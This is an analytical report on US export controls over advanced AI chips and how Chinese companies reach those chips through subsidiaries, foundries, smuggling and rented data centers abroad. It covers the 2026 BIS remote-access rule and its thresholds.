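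The test for the weaker chips in 3A090.b had stayed in § 744.23. So on the reading that worried critics, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the best ones. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, which is a good reason to doubt the reading. Some lawyers doubted it at the time. A May 2025 client note on Mondaq advised that exporters still needed licences to supply companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or parent in China.

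BIS took the same position a year later in guidance that *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes as a rare weekend release. A spokesperson told Quartz that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026). But BIS also acknowledged that exporters had been asking, and it waited a year to answer them publicly.

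Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences, "very likely at scale", according to Financial Express. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it in a formal letter that such sales required a licence.

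BIS can use an "is informed" letter like this one to impose a licence requirement on one company without changing the rules for everyone. If Nvidia, the largest supplier, obeyed its letter, it was not selling directly to Chinese subsidiaries. But Nvidia's chips also reach data centers in servers built and sold by other companies, which its letter did not bind. It is unclear from Nvidia's statement whether those companies received letters too. AMD, the other American company whose chips were at issue, did not immediately comment.

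Estimates of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought are based on weak evidence. The usual figure is "hundreds of thousands", which Financial Express takes from CNBC and Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) takes from the South China Morning Post. Each report cites one unnamed source, quite possibly the same person. Financial Express describes its source as someone in the semiconductor industry with extensive knowledge of supply chains. Neither report gives a method or a breakdown by chip type. In one sentence, Tom's Hardware applies the figure to servers, which usually hold several chips each.

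If the figure is right, it is large, since even 200,000 chips as powerful as the H100 would be about four times the 49,900 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole Tier 2 country. Tom's Hardware suggests that purchases by subsidiaries could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. They could explain some of it, but other companies were also building data centers there, and the national total doesn't show who bought the chips. There is enough evidence to suspect that companies used this route, but not enough to estimate how much computing power it supplied.

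The guidance let "bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR continue to use, store and service their chips "until further notice", even though General Prohibition 10 forbids knowingly running unlawfully exported chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence. This allowance made sense for operators who had misread a confusing rule, but it also let Chinese companies keep any chips their subsidiaries had bought. BIS gave exporters no such assurance and reminded them how to report their own violations.

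### Orders placed with chip foundries

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foundry, or contract manufacturer, to make it, which controls on sales of Nvidia's products don't prevent. Foundries such as TSMC produce chips for many designers, and a designer with a hidden Chinese owner can look like any other customer.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains a rule that BIS issued for foundries in January 2025. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a data center chip under 3A090.a, unless a trusted party shows otherwise. Designers that BIS has approved as low-risk can vouch for a chip, as can certain "authorized" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or close American allies. Alternatively, an approved packaging company, which encloses and tests the finished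 silicon, can verify that the chip has few enough transistors.

McGuire complained that the May 2026 guidance did not fix this part of the system. Financial Express reports him as saying that BIS had not restored the foundries' duty to make extra checks, while Tom's Hardware reports him as saying that BIS had not clarified whether it was enforcing that duty. In either case the presumption had a weakness, because it only classifies the chip, and whether the foundry then needs a licence depends on the destination and the customer. With the worldwide requirement unenforced, a foundry could presume that a chip was 3A090.a and still send it without a licence to a front company in Malaysia that concealed its Chinese parent.

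Chinese designers also obtained some advanced processors from TSMC and Samsung through independent packaging companies, without a US licence, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). If the packaging company could show that a chip fell outside the controls, the Chinese designer could receive it lawfully. This was avoidance rather than smuggling, at least where the company measured the chips honestly.

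A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed both openings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that designers located in China and many other countries, or with an ultimate parent there, can no longer rely on the packager's word and generally need to be approved or authorized themselves. The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, for a 3A090.a chip made on an advanced process for a designer who is neither approved nor authorized. A front company in Malaysia therefore gains much less by hiding its parent, because it must show that it qualifies.

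The new rule affects far more than AI chips. Exame reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences. The Financial Times expected BIS to grant licences for the consumer chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and that televisions and cars contain chips made on them. Designers in Israel also face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), because Israel is outside the group of countries whose companies can qualify as authorized. They need individual approval from BIS. BIS has made disguise harder by requiring proof for thousands of ordinary chips, and the policy will be tolerable only if BIS processes the applications quickly.

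### The suspended affiliates rule

The Entity List had covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could register a subsidiary under a new name that was not subject to the parent's restrictions. BIS called this gap in its lists "a significant loophole" when it announced the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025. The rule would have extended the restrictions to such subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name each one.

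The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in its notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension restored the older standard, which depends on whether an affiliate is "legally distinct" from the listed company. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the restrictions cover a listed company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary that BIS has not named. Other controls can still apply to the subsidiary, including the headquarters test if it wants to buy advanced chips.

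The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason. The date came from a diplomatic deal in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) traces the deal to the Busan Agreement of 2025, which the two governments extended in September 2026 until the same day in January.

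The rule will take effect on 10 January unless BIS acts again. The outcome probably depends more on the trade talks than on anything BIS learns about evasion. Exporters have to prepare even though another truce may end the rule. Searching the government's lists will no longer be enough, because the lists will not name the affiliates that the rule covers. Sellers will have to find out who owns each customer, which is a lot of work.

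### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to identify a buyer. *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, from the Vietnamese outlet Znews, recounts an October 2025 New York Times investigation of the company that drew on visits to four countries and interviews with more than 30 people. Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that once had ties to state-backed investors, and separated from it in 2023. It then set up a Malaysian subsidiary and spent about $2 billion on Nvidia products for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to trade records, most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that had been penalized for supplying technology to the military.

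Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings cited in The Daily Jagran's *Nvidia Row Deepens As Singapore’s Megaspeed Under Scrutiny Over Chip Diversion*. IBTimes UK's *5 Photos of Alice Huang and Jensen Huang* reports that the company's LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees. A seller would want an explanation for these figures, though they are not evidence of a crime.

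On paper, Megaspeed passes the headquarters test. Its registered owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and Nvidia has described it as having no Chinese shareholders. Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia* reports that the research organisation C4ADS found from corporate documents that Huang Le, a Chinese citizen also known as Alice Huang, became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023. In October 2023 a Singaporean director took over, and Huang reportedly stepped down as managing director. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's partner programme a month later.

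It is unclear how much changed. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* reports that Huang Le was running the company when American and Singaporean officials visited in June 2025. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, a Chinese citizen close to her, influenced the company's major decisions. Li is charged in Singapore with making false statements to the server maker Super Micro about who was buying equipment and where it would end up. The charges do not name Megaspeed, and a court has not yet ruled on them.

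American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed bought chips on behalf of Chinese companies and kept them in Southeast Asia for those companies to use remotely. Znews reports that serving Chinese customers was not necessarily illegal, but that shipping the chips for a Chinese company might be. Investigators are also looking into whether Megaspeed sent some of the chips to China, which would be smuggling. Press reports often conflate the two possibilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes a claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Znews, in a fuller account, reports that Megaspeed spent $2 billion on the chips and that officials are trying to establish whether some of them were diverted.

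The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead. In November 2026, the two departments publicly confirmed a criminal investigation. They said Megaspeed was on Nvidia's no-sell list in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of the company continued to receive large shipments for eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

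Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*, the company says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illegal transfers. Nvidia also says it visited the sites and found no sign of diversion. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had established that Megaspeed broke American rules. Much of the recent coverage concerns two matters that would not settle whether the shipments needed a licence: Huang Le's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and American officials' reported suspicion that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China rejects.

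Business Standard reports that critics have asked why the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Listing it would have cut off Megaspeed itself, but with the affiliates rule suspended, the Entity List rules would not have stopped a separately incorporated Malaysian subsidiary from continuing to buy chips unless BIS named it too.

### Smuggling

Smugglers use many of the same intermediaries, but they also have to get the chips into China and lie about where they are going. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a network that prosecutors accuse of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The network allegedly used straw buyers, put invented brand names on the goods in American warehouses and declared them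 as "adapters". In March 2026 the Department of Justice charged three people over an alleged scheme involving billions of dollars' worth of servers, so the known cases now range from thousands of chips to perhaps many tens of thousands. The best current indication of the total is a Znews report, drawing on the New York Times, that smuggling networks have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, but no method has been published for that figure. Tom's Hardware has also repeated a claim of 1.5 million from unnamed sources, but at the same assumed price those chips would have cost $45 billion, far more than the public cases involve. Smuggling and purchases by subsidiaries may therefore have supplied similar numbers of chips, but both estimates are too rough to show which supplied more.

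## Renting chips in third countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that it rents from another company, which keeps them in a data center outside China, instead of owning chips openly or through a front. Lawyers generally treated this as legal until BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026.

### Who does what

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the deal, based on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in the United States. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat had them in Jakarta by October 2025 and rents them to INF Tech, which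 signed the contract in its own name.

None of these steps clearly needed a licence. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. This is true even though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 newsletter article, describes Aivres as the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington has blacklisted. Aivres did export the racks, but to an Indonesian company. INF Tech received no chips. It says that it does no military research and complies with American export controls.

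According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the chips, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase only once it had a signed contract. BIS now says that its 2023 ban on exports "for" companies headquartered in China covered at least some rentals. If so, chips that Indosat bought to fill one Chinese company's order seem much more likely to fall under the ban than spare capacity that a Chinese customer rents later.

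The customer also has to get its data to the chips. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, as Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data center, which would be about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers flew because they thought that sending the data over the internet could take months. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, it would have taken about a week:

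- 80 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 640 trillion bits
- 640 trillion ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

So they evidently could not count on a connection that fast. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 74 days, which fits their estimate better.

The results the engineers took home were much smaller, at several hundred gigabytes including the model's weights. A gigabit connection could carry 500 gigabytes in a little over an hour, so the company could have sent the weights back over the network instead. Getting the training data in was the hard part. The team had spent more than eight weeks preparing it, because it would be difficult to change much once the drives had left China.

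This developer was less open than INF Tech about who was renting. It had first used the data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data center asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. It also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid attention at customs. A week after the story appeared, the Malaysian government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025).

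### Why BIS treated computing time as a service

In October 2008 a cloud company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it was exporting anything when it let customers run programs on its computers. BIS (2009) answered no, because providing computing capacity doesn't involve sending the customer goods, software or technology. Sending the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, would be an export.

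BIS then considered who exports the results that a customer takes away. The provider was not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from the results. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. So when the customer was abroad, the results had no exporter unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

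Under the opinion, the company also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. However, Americans still need a licence for any service they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This requirement depends on what the provider knows, and the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running.

In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS addressed deemed exports. It reasoned that if the provider does not export its customers' data, it makes no deemed export when a foreign engineer on its staff sees that data while maintaining the system. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) complained that the two opinions covered few situations and left compliance to the user. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic of the 2009 opinion a little odd.

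The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. The user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software has left the country. This held even for controlled encryption software used by a foreign government. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist view" of exports. Someone abroad who runs Adobe Photoshop on a distant server can do everything they could with a copy on their own computer, apart from a slight lag.

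That objection applies with more force to AI training, because a company that rents chips to train a model keeps the model after the rental ends, while a Photoshop subscriber loses the software. Still, BIS was probably reading its regulations correctly. Congress and the agency had written them to control things that move. In 2008 the company that asked BIS had described its business as storing data and running set programs, and nobody was asking about renting clusters of chips to customers who were forbidden to buy them.

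The opinions also left BIS with more power over data centers abroad than over those in the United States, a distinction Tan (2026) draws in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. A data center in Malaysia has to import its chips, so BIS can require a licence for them and make the licence depend on who will use them. When a data center in Virginia buys chips domestically, there is no export to license, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Closing that gap would probably require legislation such as the stalled Remote Access Security Act.

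Whether rented chips have been exported depends on where they are, and the provider's nationality can mislead. Oracle is an American company, but its chips in Batam, Indonesia, are exports. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* cites a Reuters investigation that found Chinese state-linked bodies using restricted chips through the two American providers. Their nationality doesn't show where the chips were, because an American provider can serve a customer from Singapore as easily as from Virginia. Amazon said it complied with American law.

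Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States too, though there is much less evidence of it. They seem to prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. That preference may weaken now that renting in third countries has become harder. In *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, industry insiders say Chinese companies are looking at data centers in the United States and Europe, which they would use through local companies with no obvious ties to China. The insiders expect the Chinese companies to struggle to find clusters large enough to train new models.

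### The larger customers

Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, rents AI chips from the Japanese firm Datasection. Tan gives the deal as $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. But according to the Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, 15,000 is Datasection's total, and Tencent's contracts cover a "significant portion" of it. The chips are mainly in Japan and Australia, both close American allies.

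Tencent does not appear to deal with Datasection directly. W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that Datasection received 30.5 billion yen through NauNau Japan, an intermediary in Tokyo, in the financial year to March 2026. That was essentially all of its revenue from AI infrastructure. Datasection says only that the customer behind NauNau is one of the world's largest cloud providers. A supplier who checked Datasection's ownership and address would have found a Japanese company with a Japanese client.

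ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, planned a larger arrangement in Malaysia, in which a company called Aolani Cloud would buy chips from Aivres, INF Tech's supplier, for ByteDance to use. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes the plan, though its headline prematurely presents the chips as deployed. Aolani said in March 2026 that it was running about $100 million worth of hardware, and in November bankers were still reassessing whether to finance its purchases for ByteDance, according to the Hindustan Times article.

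ByteDance probably already rents a lot of computing power abroad. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". Alibaba also trains its newest models in Southeast Asia. A data center executive in Singapore told TechSpot that this was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while staying within the rules.

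Some Chinese companies would rather own the chips than rent them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure that ChinaTalk cites. BIS returned every application without acting on it. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

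The accusation against Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, is much less specific. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions claims that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand, but doesn't say how many chips were used or name a data center or contract. China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded. Separately, Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that Moonshot and three other Chinese developers had trained recent models on Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk points out that they could only have rented or smuggled such chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin), says that Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centers. This separate evidence makes it likely that Moonshot rents chips abroad, but doesn't show that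 it does so in Thailand.

### How much computing power China rents

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Business Standard reports it as a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. IFP adds up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It converts them all to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The underlying figures appear in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report:

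| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Made in China, imported legally or smuggled | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

"A quarter" is therefore a generous rounding of 22 per cent. The forecast share is larger for 2027, when rental would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China adds. IFP was urging the US government to restrict rental at the time, so the forecast presumably assumes no new restrictions.

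ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share is close to IFP's, but its estimates imply a larger total. It puts rental at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and at a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If 1.2 million is also about a fifth of all China's computing power, the total is about 6 million, well above IFP's 4.6 million. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. It then revised its model of China's total supply, and it calls the new numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

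*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is nearly twice IFP's estimate of all the compute China has.

The range is wide because data center operators don't name their customers, and customers often sign contracts through other companies. Researchers can estimate how many chips a site holds, but they have to infer who uses them. ChinaTalk relies partly on data from the research group Epoch AI. In those data, sites in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. About 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor. If ByteDance turned out to use only half of DayOne's capacity, the national estimate would change noticeably.

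The deals that journalists have documented cover only a small part of the estimated total. INF Tech's 2,304 chips, all 15,000 of Datasection's and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance add up to about 53,000. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly 2.3 times that of an H100, so these chips come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is around a tenth of what IFP and ChinaTalk estimate China rents, even counting chips that may never have arrived. The rest of their estimate depends on inferences about who the tenants are.

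Even King's lower bound is large compared with what Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power from leading AI chips. That figure excludes computing power they rent, so comparing ownership alone overstates how far behind they are.

### Whether to restrict rental

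The basic argument for restricting rental is that Chinese companies can use rented Blackwell chips to train the same models that the US ban on buying those chips is meant to prevent. Tan accepts this, except for uses that need the chip on site, such as autonomous weapons. Mike Lawler, the congressman behind the Remote Access Security Act, calls rental the "weakest link" in the controls. King notes that Washington reportedly caps H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer but has set no cap on how many better chips the same customer may rent.

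There is decent evidence that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back. The Hindustan Times article reports that DeepSeek limited its chatbot in November 2026 to free up chips for training, and that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. ChinaTalk's model suggests that for every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that Washington actually stops, China's frontier computing power would fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Chinese models could fall behind by less than the hardware does, because developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

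Some analysts reply that individual renters are too small to matter. According to Tan, they think INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the frontier of 2026, but a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to matter. DeepSeek's V3 model impressed American developers when it came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China. INF Tech has more and better chips. The objection about size also doesn't apply to ByteDance or Tencent.

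A better argument for not restricting rental is that the United States can use it to learn about Chinese AI development. American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and the providers could monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they don't. A Chinese developer on an American cloud might therefore reveal a lot about its progress. But Chinese companies seem to have chosen third countries partly to avoid such scrutiny, and the United States can learn very little from a Malaysian data center whose tenant is a shell company.

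The intelligence argument therefore supports moving rental to American providers more than it supports the market that existed before November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, examines that option. Rhodium estimates that if Washington steered Chinese customers to the large American cloud companies, the United States would have 7 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027 and 3 or 5 times as much in 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027 instead of 6. The strict scenario also assumes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 sales, so rental accounts for only part of the difference.

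Leverage is harder to assess because both sides cite it in their favour. Opponents of restrictions say that Washington can cut off rental only once and should save the threat for a crisis. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, partly supports this view. It points out that a provider can measure a customer's use and shut it off at any time, which is impossible with a chip that has been sold. GovAI uses the point to argue for controls aimed at the heaviest users.

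But the threat loses value the longer Washington waits, because Beijing has been pushing its companies toward Chinese chips and a cut-off would hurt them less each year. A cut-off also can't take back a model that the customer has already trained. It depends on the provider's cooperation too, and Washington can expect more of that from Oracle than from a data center that advised its customer to set up a Malaysian front. Supporters of restrictions add that Chinese companies would have more reason to bargain over H200s if they could not rent something better.

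New controls risk retaliation from China. China answered the affiliates rule in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, and Tan notes that the country makes 93 per cent of the world's supply of a kind of magnet that American weapons makers need. The truce that followed suggests that Washington could also trade away a new control in negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce called the November 2026 rule an abuse of export controls. Rhodium expects fear of worse retaliation to keep Washington from enforcing its controls fully.

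Critics also worry that restrictions will drive customers to Chinese chips, because foreign data centers might decide that American chips come with too many questions about their tenants. In *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, written after the October 2022 controls, the Georgetown University think tank CSET advised against restricting Chinese access to cloud services, partly because it expected adverse consequences and partly because it doubted that restrictions were feasible. For now, data centers have few Chinese chips to switch to. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, too few to meet demand even within China. The new rule has also left Asian data centers with spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so their owners need tenants more than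 chips.

Chinese developers will try to switch to Chinese chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, and success would show others that they can do without Nvidia. Jensen Huang has long argued that controls speed up this switch and that China should stay dependent on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, replies that Beijing has already decided to become independent whatever Washington does. A more practical reply to Huang is that Huawei already has enough customers. American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips it can produce, and extra orders from developers who have lost their rented clusters won't change that quickly.

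## The 2026 United States rule on remote access and its gaps

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule restricting chip rental, called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing controls.

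The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, restricts remote access largely by controlling the supply of chips. For example, a Taiwanese server maker that sells Nvidia chips to a data center in Japan now needs a licence if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The server maker has to ask who will use the chips, even though Japan is a close ally and even if the buyer has no Chinese owners.

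### How the new licence requirement works

Section 744.24 applies in every foreign country and covers the chips in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in 4A090, along with related software and technology. It restricts use by the companies that the headquarters test already covers, which are those from a D:5 country or Macau. Many foreign products fall outside the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of them, but under the BIS rule a company cannot use this allowance if it has reason to know of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight.

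A suppler needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of that use, as the EAR broadly defines the term. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to produce them. These checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review notes that BIS included ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

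A licence is necessary when restricted customers get access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips. BIS counts all of these customers at a data center together, so ten Chinese startups that each rent 80 H100s would put the data center over the limit (800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million). It also adds up their use across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A digital link between the sites is enough. A large cloud company that runs its sites this way may have to add up its Chinese customers' use across several countries.

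A data center can also come under the rule after its chips arrive. If an operator in Japan buys chips for German customers and rents them to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator must then get a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn their buyers about this requirement.

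Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million threshold, and did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The second omission is a problem because it is hard to say what an operator has transferred if it has rented the same chips to the same Chinese tenant since 2025 and has neither received anything new nor changed what it does. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that don't obtain a licence "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main sanction would be to cut off their supply of new chips.

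BIS made one notable exception, for data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) stresses that the definition is narrow and excludes any system that also generates text, images, video or software. ByteDance could in principle use rented chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot. The same chips can do either job, so BIS would need records of what they ran to know whether a report was true.

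No licence exceptions currently apply under § 744.24. BIS will review applications case by case, which is a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces when it tries to buy the chips. BIS could refuse nearly every application or approve most of them without changing the rule.

### The threshold in chips

BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into hardware. Dividing it by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips that would exceed it:

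- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 334 chips
- B300, a newer Blackwell chip: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2, so 223 chips

The best-documented rental deals far exceed the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta are B200s, they total 82.9 million TPP, or 6.9 times the threshold. Datasection's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times. Tencent uses only part of Datasection's capacity, but 334 of those chips, just over 2 per cent, would be enough to reach the threshold.

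The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. But the Diffusion Rule counted shipments, so a buyer could have built up a larger cluster over several years, while the new threshold applies to the capacity that restricted customers can use and does not reset each year.

A site at the threshold would also be easy to overlook. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, before cooling and other equipment. According to National Law Review, BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

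### Licences for five countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of quantity or use. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk that someone there will divert the chips. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chips.

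The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the products, their TPP, the quantities and the dates. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But § 744.24 still applies to the American company, which needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

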